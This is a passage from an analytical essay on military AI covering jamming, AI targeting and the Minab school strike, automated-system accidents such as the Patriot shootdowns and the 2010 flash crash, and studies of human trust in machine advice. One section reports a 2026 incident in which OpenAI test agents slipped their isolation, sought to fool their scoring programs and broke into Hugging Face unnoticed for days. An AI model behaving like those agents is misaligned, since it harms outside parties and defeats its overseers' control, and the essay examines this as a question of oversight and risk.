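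He therefore doubts that even a leader who believed AI had improved the odds would plan such a strike in cold blood. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Testing would do little to ease that fear, because the defender can't rehearse the attack either. Its generals can harden their communications and scatter their launchers, but they can offer the president only simulations as evidence that enough missiles would survive an AI-guided strike.

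## Recent wars: software updates, countermeasures and the spread of AI

War tests a weapon in a way no exercise can, because the enemy is trying to make it fail. Since 2022, the wars in Ukraine and Iran have produced a lot of this evidence on military AI and on earlier weapons that depend on signals and software, though much of it went out of date within months.

### A guided shell under jamming

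The best figures are for Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, not AI. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, estimated the latest version's reliability at 97%, against a requirement of 90%. The shell is meant to land within ten metres of its target.

Ukrainian crews fired nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to Kyiv Post's summary of American newspaper reports on a confidential Ukrainian study. The 6% is uncertain because the data for the later months were incomplete. Two artillery commanders said the fall in accuracy was serious enough for Ukraine to stop using the shell, The Japan Times (2024) reported.

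GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out. A jammed shell has to rely on its own motion sensors, which are less accurate. The 97% figure from 2014 could still be correct as a measure of how often the shell functioned, but Russia had changed the conditions in which the shell had to function. If the decline was steady, the hit rate halved about every two months, and a planner who relied on a four-month-old figure would have overestimated it more than threefold.

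Other weapons had similar problems. Ukraine stopped using several types of Western munition because of jamming, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. Leaked American documents suggested that jamming was also affecting the JDAM, a GPS-guided bomb. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* recounts that American forces wanted this bomb after the 1991 Gulf War because they needed a precision weapon that worked in all weather. GPS guidance worked through the cloud and smoke that had interfered with laser-guided bombs, but it made the new bomb dependent on a radio signal.

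### Drones and their countermeasures

Small drones also suffered from jamming, but Ukrainians could modify them more easily than an imported shell. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes how Ukrainians responded by adapting ELRS and Betaflight, civilian software for radio control and flight. Their versions show the pilot where jamming is strong and switch channels automatically. An enemy could in theory learn the switching pattern and send false signals, but Schwennesen finds Russian forces much better at flooding the airwaves with noise.

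Fibre-optic drones were another answer to jamming. They unwind a thin glass thread as they fly, and the pilot's commands travel along it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls such drones impossible to jam and harder to detect. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a later change to the design: a Ukrainian technician's workshop puts electronics in the hollow core of the spool, a space that the Russians fill with explosives.

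According to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Steckler, 2026), senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted drones controlled through fibre-optic cable because they looked primitive, which gave Russia an early advantage. An analyst who followed only the drones' software would have missed the switch to cable, because it was a change in hardware.

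The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimates how long a new battlefield technology stayed in service in Ukraine before something replaced it.

| Period | Time in service |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 7 months |
| 2023 | 5–6 months |
| 2024 | 3–4 months |
| Early 2025 | 4–6 weeks |

These are rounded estimates for battlefield technology in general, so they don't measure how often software changes or how soon a countermeasure follows. They do fit other accounts. The Kyiv Independent describes a loop in which Ukraine builds a drone, Russia finds a countermeasure, and each side then adjusts in response to the other. According to the newspaper, a system that takes ten years to develop may be useless before it reaches the front. The Patriot was also updated frequently in 1991, but Iraq was not redesigning its missiles in response.

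### What AI guidance does

Jamming also gave drone makers a reason to use AI. In terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone close to a target and marks the target on the screen. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. A person still chooses the target, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300. If the report is right, adding the module to a $500 drone would cut the cost per drone that reaches its target from at least $2,500 to between $1,000 and about $1,150.

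This evidence is weaker than the record for Excalibur. The success rates are broad ranges, and Steckler gives no number of flights. He also notes that the strikes remain imprecise, so many drones that arrive may do little damage. Companies that sell drones have an interest in reporting good numbers, so their admissions of weakness are more informative. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming, in which groups of drones coordinate with each other, "overstated".

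Software does worse when it has to find the target itself. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it would work better in a massive offensive against targets in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator.

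According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Both sides in Ukraine deliberately create poor visibility with smokescreens, decoys and heat-masking cloaks.

The US Air Force had a more troubling result in 2021, when an experimental targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions although its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. This is a measured case of own-side opacity, since an officer who trusted the confidence score would have expected 90 correct identifications in 100 and received about 25. All these figures are old by the standards of AI, and the Pentagon has since added newer models to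 Maven, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error to look for than to how often Maven makes them now.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The article also lists Gaza and Venezuela as places where armed forces have used AI, but use alone is not evidence that the technology is reliable.

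Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. These processing rates, which Steckler quotes, don't show how many of the targets were correct.

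On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The site was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, but the school had been walled off from the base years earlier and had its own website.

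Officials told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The available reporting doesn't show that AI chose the school by itself. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had still not released the findings and said the investigation was continuing.

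The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case the software worked as Palantir intended but some of its users misunderstood what it was meant to do. Testing how well Maven recognises objects would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

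Speed made the error harder to catch, but it doesn't fully explain it. If a proper check takes one person half an hour, checking 5,000 targets a day would require about 104 people working around the clock. The first day's 1,000 targets would have required only about 21, and the United States had chosen when to start the war. Yet Military Times, citing Politico, reported that in February the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Someone checking the target for half an hour might still have missed the analyst's note in the separate database, but would almost certainly have found the school's website.

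Nobody can calculate Maven's error rate from one case. A UN-backed mission also examined a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people, and found reasonable grounds to believe that both attacks were war crimes. To estimate the rate, an investigator would have to check a sample drawn from all 13,000 targets, including those that nobody complained about.

### Why Iran says little about a war between equals

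The figures from Iran could still impress a government thinking about war with a stronger enemy, but they come from favourable conditions. Many of the targets were fixed installations, far less concealed than most positions in Ukraine. The attackers chose the opening day and had years to collect information, although Minab shows that they did not keep all of it current.

A strong opponent would attack the system that finds the targets. Maven needs satellite images, drone video, radar data and working links between them. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and strike its data infrastructure.

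The effects of these problems multiply. Suppose software recognises 60% of targets in clear conditions and always receives usable data, so that it identifies 60 targets out of 100. If smoke and camouflage cut recognition to 30%, and jamming blocks half the data, it identifies 15. A general who multiplied the Iranian strike rate by the number of Chinese bases would be assuming that neither recognition nor the supply of data got worse.

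Iran also shows that the number of targets is a poor guide to the result of a war. Steckler judges that the bombing struggled to produce favourable outcomes despite its scale, and compares it with the vast number of sorties over Vietnam. In October 2026 CNN was still reporting on plans for further American strikes, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Iran should weaken any government's belief that faster targeting makes wars short, and this lesson will probably still apply after the next update to Maven.

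### New models within thirty days

The Pentagon wants to replace its AI models much faster than before. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which he calls the Department of War (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that the strategy requires the department to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

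The order's wording is somewhat weaker. Hegseth told the department's chief AI office to arrange with vendors a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The order is meant to make fast replacement possible and doesn't oblige every unit to change models each month. Even so, deployment within 30 days would be much faster than in the past. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

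Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An update can invalidate earlier test results, and 30 days leaves little time to replace them. A tester who wanted 3,000 trials without a failure for each new model would have to complete 100 a day.

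The Pentagon has missed ambitious targets before. In 2023, under a programme called Replicator, it promised several thousand autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had received hundreds, Steckler writes. A rival therefore can't tell from the January strategy whether American units have new models after 30 days or after a year.

In wartime, that uncertainty is an advantage. Hegseth wants the Department of War to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and the war in Ukraine shows why. Before a war, the same uncertainty leaves the Pentagon with the problem Japan had in 1904, because an improvement can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it.

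### How far behind is the rival?

Models also spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) had raised the possibility that commercial development would spread military AI rapidly and limit the advantage of moving first.

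But the diffusion lag between two armed forces also depends on how long each takes to put a model to use. If the rival has to wait for an open model as good as the one that the first state already has, the first state's lead is

lead = gap between the models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

The table uses Epoch's four months, along with the Pentagon's target of one month and the 18 months that GPT-4 took.

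| Own fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 18 months | 21 months |
| 18 months | 1 month | 13 months behind |

A slow bureaucracy can therefore cause a delay several times as long as a state's research lead. The first state in the table would be in a worse position if its rival had good laboratories of its own or stole the model on the day of its release. The table also shows why counting AI models is a poor way to judge which side is ahead. A government may be tempted to fight while it has a short lead, as in models of preventive war, but only if it knows it has one.

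### What a copied model leaves out

An armed force needs more than a fielded model to have a working capability. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, argued that AI makes prediction easier, but that armed forces must still supply good data and decide what they want. Both are hard to do in war, and an enemy has good reason to interfere. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to bring uncertainty and friction inside military organisations, not quick robotic victories. The school strike in Minab fits their argument well, because a rival with exact copies of Maven and Claude and the same faulty database could have struck the same school.

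First, a copied model comes without the data needed to adapt it. Even the United States struggles with its own data. The manager of an army AI project said in 2024 that the army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. The US Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of what its warships' sensors record, according to an official cited by Steckler. A stolen American target-recognition model would have been trained on the equipment that American forces expected to meet, so the thief would still need pictures of American equipment to train it to find American forces.

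The model also has to run on the weapon's onboard computer. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A larger computer needs more power and a heavier battery, which a cheap drone can't carry. Some hardware does spread, however. Ukrainian and Russian drones have both used Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia buys through grey-market dealers despite sanctions.

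Effective organisation is harder to acquire than technology. In Iraq in 2006, American commanders paired Apache helicopters with drones, and one of them recalled that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, against 80% for either working alone. From 2014 the US Army tried to build on this by pairing Apaches with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons, says units began to leave their Shadows at home when they went to war. The army nevertheless named his squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the idea. It was still publishing praise for the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, so a foreign army that learned from these publications would have copied an approach that had failed.

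In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) conclude that the US military may have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. They recommend ways of fighting that use large numbers, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", which leaves junior commanders free to decide how to carry out an order. A software update cannot make these changes. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* adds that the air force needs engineers inside its units and has trouble keeping skilled people. Organisation also distinguished Germany's armoured divisions in 1940.

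The slow parts of military AI are also easier to observe than the model. An attaché can't see the learned values inside a neural network, but may notice whether a rival trains with hundreds of drones at once, builds factories for them or lets young officers act when their radios fail. These signs don't show how accurate the software is, but they may show that a rival with an excellent model is unable to use it.

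### What an outsider learns

Combat use reduces uncertainty. Before 2022, nobody outside Russia could be sure how well its jammers would work against American shells in a large war. By 2024, governments knew from press reports that they could work very well. But the Ukrainian data on Excalibur end in August 2023, nine months before the reports reached the press in May 2024. At the pace The Strategist gives for 2024, battlefield technology would go through two or three generations in that time.

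A foreign staff should learn more from why a system failed than from how often it failed, because the causes tend to last longer than the rates. Excalibur's 6% hit rate applies only to a few months on particular fronts, but the shell will depend on a faint radio signal until engineers give it another way to steer. Camouflage will probably interfere with image recognition for years, although the share of targets it hides will change. However, the causes of failure are often secret, and a hit rate is much easier to put in a briefing.

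Foreign staffs can also choose the numbers that suit them. An optimist about AI can cite drones that reach their targets 70–80% of the time and 5,000 targets processed in a day, while a sceptic can cite accuracy below 30% in bad conditions and the school in Minab. These are all real reports, but they concern different systems, tasks and dates. British observers of tanks in Spain could likewise each find evidence for the view they already held.

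The countries at war learn faster. When a Ukrainian crew's drones stop reaching their targets, the crew knows within hours that something has changed, and the workshop may have a fix in weeks. The United States and China get no such feedback about a war against each other. They can watch the fighting in Ukraine and Iran, but neither can find out how its latest model would cope with the other's latest countermeasure.

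A publicised failure gives rivals shared evidence about a weapon. When American and Chinese officers both read that jamming had defeated Excalibur, their estimates of the shell's accuracy probably moved closer together. But suppose the Pentagon then updates the shell's guidance and tests it in secret. American planners may now believe that it hits 55% of the time again, while Chinese planners still rely on the 6% reported in newspapers. Because only the fault was made public, the two governments may disagree more about the shell's accuracy than they did before the war in Ukraine revealed the problem.

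## Accidents: automated systems that failed faster than people could react

Drone crews usually have time to find a way to counter jamming. But if both sides in a crisis rely on automated systems, those systems can trigger each other before anyone notices a problem.

### How two sets of sensible rules can start a fight

Suppose two navies send uncrewed patrol boats to a disputed reef. Boat A switches on its targeting radar when an armed vessel comes within five kilometres. Boat B jams any targeting radar that points at it. Boat A treats jamming as preparation for an attack and fires a warning shot. Boat B treats a shell landing nearby as an attack and shoots back. Each navy could defend its rules, since neither boat may shoot to hit unless the other has fired first.

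If each reaction takes five seconds, boat B is shooting to hit 15 seconds after the radar comes on. An officer ashore who needs a minute to read the alert and look at the video will be reviewing a fight that has already happened. Machine-speed escalation is possible whenever

number of reactions × time per reaction < time a person needs to review them

For a clash to escalate, the reactions also have to grow. Suppose boat A answers any hostile act with 0.8 times as much force, and boat B with 1.5 times as much. Each round of action and reaction multiplies the force by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about six times its original level. If both boats followed A's rule, each round would multiply the force by 0.64 and the clash would soon die out. If A's navy tested its boats only against each other, it would see every clash fade. To predict a clash with B, it would need the other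 navy's rules, which are secret and may change with the next update.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the warning, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that the satellites picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds.

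Horowitz calls this false alarm the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly caused a nuclear war. It is hard to say how close it came, since Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. No American system was reacting to Oko, which could only inform people, not launch anything. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which most accounts describe as more automated. If it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

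Petrov judged the alarm false because he distrusted Oko, the Soviet early-warning system. Automation bias might lead a future officer to accept a similar warning, especially from software with a better reputation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, whose clock fault had contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991, was used again in the 2003 war against Iraq. It had a semi-automatic mode, in which it fired only if an operator authorised it, and an automatic mode, in which it fired unless an operator stopped it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriots operate in lower and much more crowded airspace. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned in 1992 against relying on the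 automatic mode.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to The Register (2004). Both of the Tornado's crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery destroyed the Tornado three minutes after that classification, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

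The Tornado's identification system had failed, and the Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad for the known threat from Iraq. A British defence minister told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules (Caplin, 2004). Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft because, according to the ministry's inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that crews had learned to fire early and trust the system.

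Commanders then kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which worked something like a trading halt because nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

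The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred their crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. No more Patriots were launched in that campaign. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but a country under heavy missile attack could not safely have imposed the same restriction.

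According to Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements because there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. A tester would have needed about 60,000 trials without a failure to show in advance that the rate was below one in 20,000.

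The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Automation was useful in a war where some of the threats were real, but in a crisis before war there may be no incoming missiles, in which case any automatic shot would be a mistake.

A third incident in 2003 came closest to the patrol boat example. An American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the Patriot had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal. However, the F-16 had a pilot, and the exchange went no further.

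### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer a better example of automated systems reacting to each other. The main account of the 2010 crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. Its program set the pace of sales by trading volume, without regard to price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the first sales raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

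By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, according to regulators' findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Long-term sellers had sold 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers had bought. Orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares was down about 9% at its lowest.

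At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. Nobody had to find the cause first, which would have been impossible in five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its account.

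*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of trading records, finds that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. Yet in a survey the month after the crash, more than 80% of American retail advisers named reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors. In the regulators' account, the crash could happen without any program malfunctioning or breaking a rule. The regulators found no manipulation, although American prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating E-Mini prices on the day of the crash.

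The crash was also slow enough for people to act. More than 13 minutes passed between the first sale and the pause, but people did not yet understand what was happening.

### Hugging Face, July 2026: an owner that did not know

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking skills, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated anyway, and about 700 joined the attack.

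Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Most already had an answer the scoring program would have accepted, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack did not improve their scores.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
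| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

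OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover its part in it. Its staff did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not explain why they ended then. Other agents remained active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July.

This is unusually clear evidence that a system can be opaque to its own side, because OpenAI owned the computers and could read the agents' reasoning as text. Its ignorance had partly ordinary causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. One team had seen the unauthorised messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know their significance. The analyst's note about the school in Minab had gone astray in a similar way. *OpenAI, independent firms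 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Inspection afterwards was also difficult, much more so than checking Butt's photographs had been. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

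The break-in was not a military case, and it unfolded over days, but a government could easily end up in OpenAI's position. If its experimental cyber agents entered a rival's military network during a crisis, the rival would see an attack and demand an explanation. The government would sincerely deny responsibility, and when the rival learned the truth, it would probably conclude that the denial had been a lie. Better communication between the two governments would not have helped, because the one responsible did not know what its agents had done.

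### Why war has no trading halt

Scharre, who raised the prospect of a "flash war", points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that a regulator can force competing traders to accept a halt, whereas states would have to arrange one among themselves. After the 2010 crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. The E-Mini pause worked because the exchange ran the market and could stop everyone at once, a power nobody has over two rival navies.

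A pause in fighting would also have different effects from the 2010 pause in trading, which brought back buyers who helped to steady prices. In a battle, a pause would let both sides reload, and a side that stopped first would be exposed if the other kept shooting. Nor could anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades.

Physical weapons have some brakes that markets lack. A computer can trade in milliseconds, whereas a boat at 30 knots needs about 11 minutes to cover ten kilometres. Boats also run out of ammunition. A clash between two boats might end within a minute with both wrecked, and their governments would then have hours to decide what to do. These brakes would be much weaker if a government connected its boats, aircraft and missile batteries to a single automated network. Distance also does little to slow a cyberattack.

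There is no documented case of two states' automated weapons escalating against each other. That is only mildly reassuring, because armed forces have rarely used such weapons where this could happen. Scharre notes that the speed of combat has so far required automation mainly in narrow jobs, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles from incoming missiles. Of the four main cases here, only the flash crash involved automated systems with different owners reacting to one another, and those were trading programs, not weapons. The evidence is much better for a simpler kind of accident, in which one system makes a mistake and its crew trusts it.

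### Time gained and control kept

Automation can also give people more time. Horowitz argues that faster detection of a missile launch could reduce the pressure to strike first on a false warning. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to confirm the launch. If software cut the confirmation time to four minutes, leaders would have 26 minutes to decide instead of 20.

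The extra six minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning. In 2003 the Patriot classified the Tornado quickly, but the crew should then have waited. Faster weapons could also use up the time that faster detection saves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to address.

Horowitz also thinks many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders do not want to lose control over whether a conflict escalates. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden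 and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

These are good reasons to doubt that a major power will soon let software start a nuclear war. They apply less well to a patrol boat, where the stakes look smaller and a slow reaction could mean losing the boat. Scharre calls this a security dilemma: one state's faster weapons make its rivals less secure and push them to automate too. A commander who wants to keep control may still give some up if the enemy's machines react faster. Horowitz himself expects states that fear losing their nuclear forces to a first strike to be more tempted to automate, and mentions North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples.

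Keeping a person in charge can also mean very little in practice. Hawley says American air-defence systems have had to operate under "positive human control" for decades, but nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. If the crew lacks the training to question a Patriot system's output, the system is in effect fully automatic.

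### An agreement on autonomous incidents

As a partial remedy, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would create a forum for states to share information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy. The United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

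The proposal is only an outline, and no forum could interrupt a 15-second clash. But a forum could serve some of the purpose of a trading halt before and after one. Navies could tell each other which boats are uncrewed and how close another vessel can safely come. If two boats still fired on each other, their governments would have an established channel for explaining what had happened, and could pause to use it before either ordered a response.

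States would have reason not to reveal when their boats react, because a rival could learn how to provoke them or stay just out of reach. A state's claim that an attack was an accident would be hard to believe, since it could attack on purpose and blame the software. The claim would be more convincing if the state also withdrew its boats from the area or handed over their records, because an attacker would be reluctant to do either. A navy that needed nine days to find out what its own boat had done could not offer a credible explanation in time.

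A state could also build a halt into its own systems without a treaty. It could require a boat to stop after one warning shot until an officer clears it to continue. The rule would put the boat at a disadvantage against an enemy without one, so navies might accept it more readily in peacetime patrols than in war. Officers would also need to know exactly which order ends the pause, as the loss of the F/A-18 showed.

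## Experiments: people and language models in simulated crises

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to trust their computer. Researchers who want to know why crews trust such systems have few incidents to study, but in an experiment they can give hundreds of people the same advice, change one detail at a time and count how often people accept it. Some researchers have also had language models play national leaders. These experiments can't reproduce a war, but they can test whether people respond to what they are told about a system's reliability, and whether a language model would correct a leader's mistakes or repeat them.

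### Friend or enemy

*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings, wing tips and tail whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong.

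In the five easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* estimates rates of about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets in rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

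The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without a time limit, they were right 77% of the time. The public was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, so they may have had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The researchers think military education explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

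They also varied the description of the adviser. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds after the first description and 4.6% after the second. The description made almost no difference in the public sample (11.7% against 11.4%), but it did make a difference in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the sample came. Switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high for both groups, so the ratio between the cadets' two figures is more reliable than the figures themselves.

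In this experiment, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets gained nothing by giving it more weight. The researchers take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but that would be true only if the description had been informative. Officers who respond to claims about testing depend on those claims being accurate. They would be careful with an unfinished system if its developer admitted that it was unfinished, but not if a contractor told them it was proven.

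The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, so the number of easier rounds in which the public received AI advice of any kind should be about

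702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560

If the paper's total of 1,592 includes nearly all those rounds, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers say their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answer.

Crews sometimes reject correct information from a machine. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it and shot the aircraft down.

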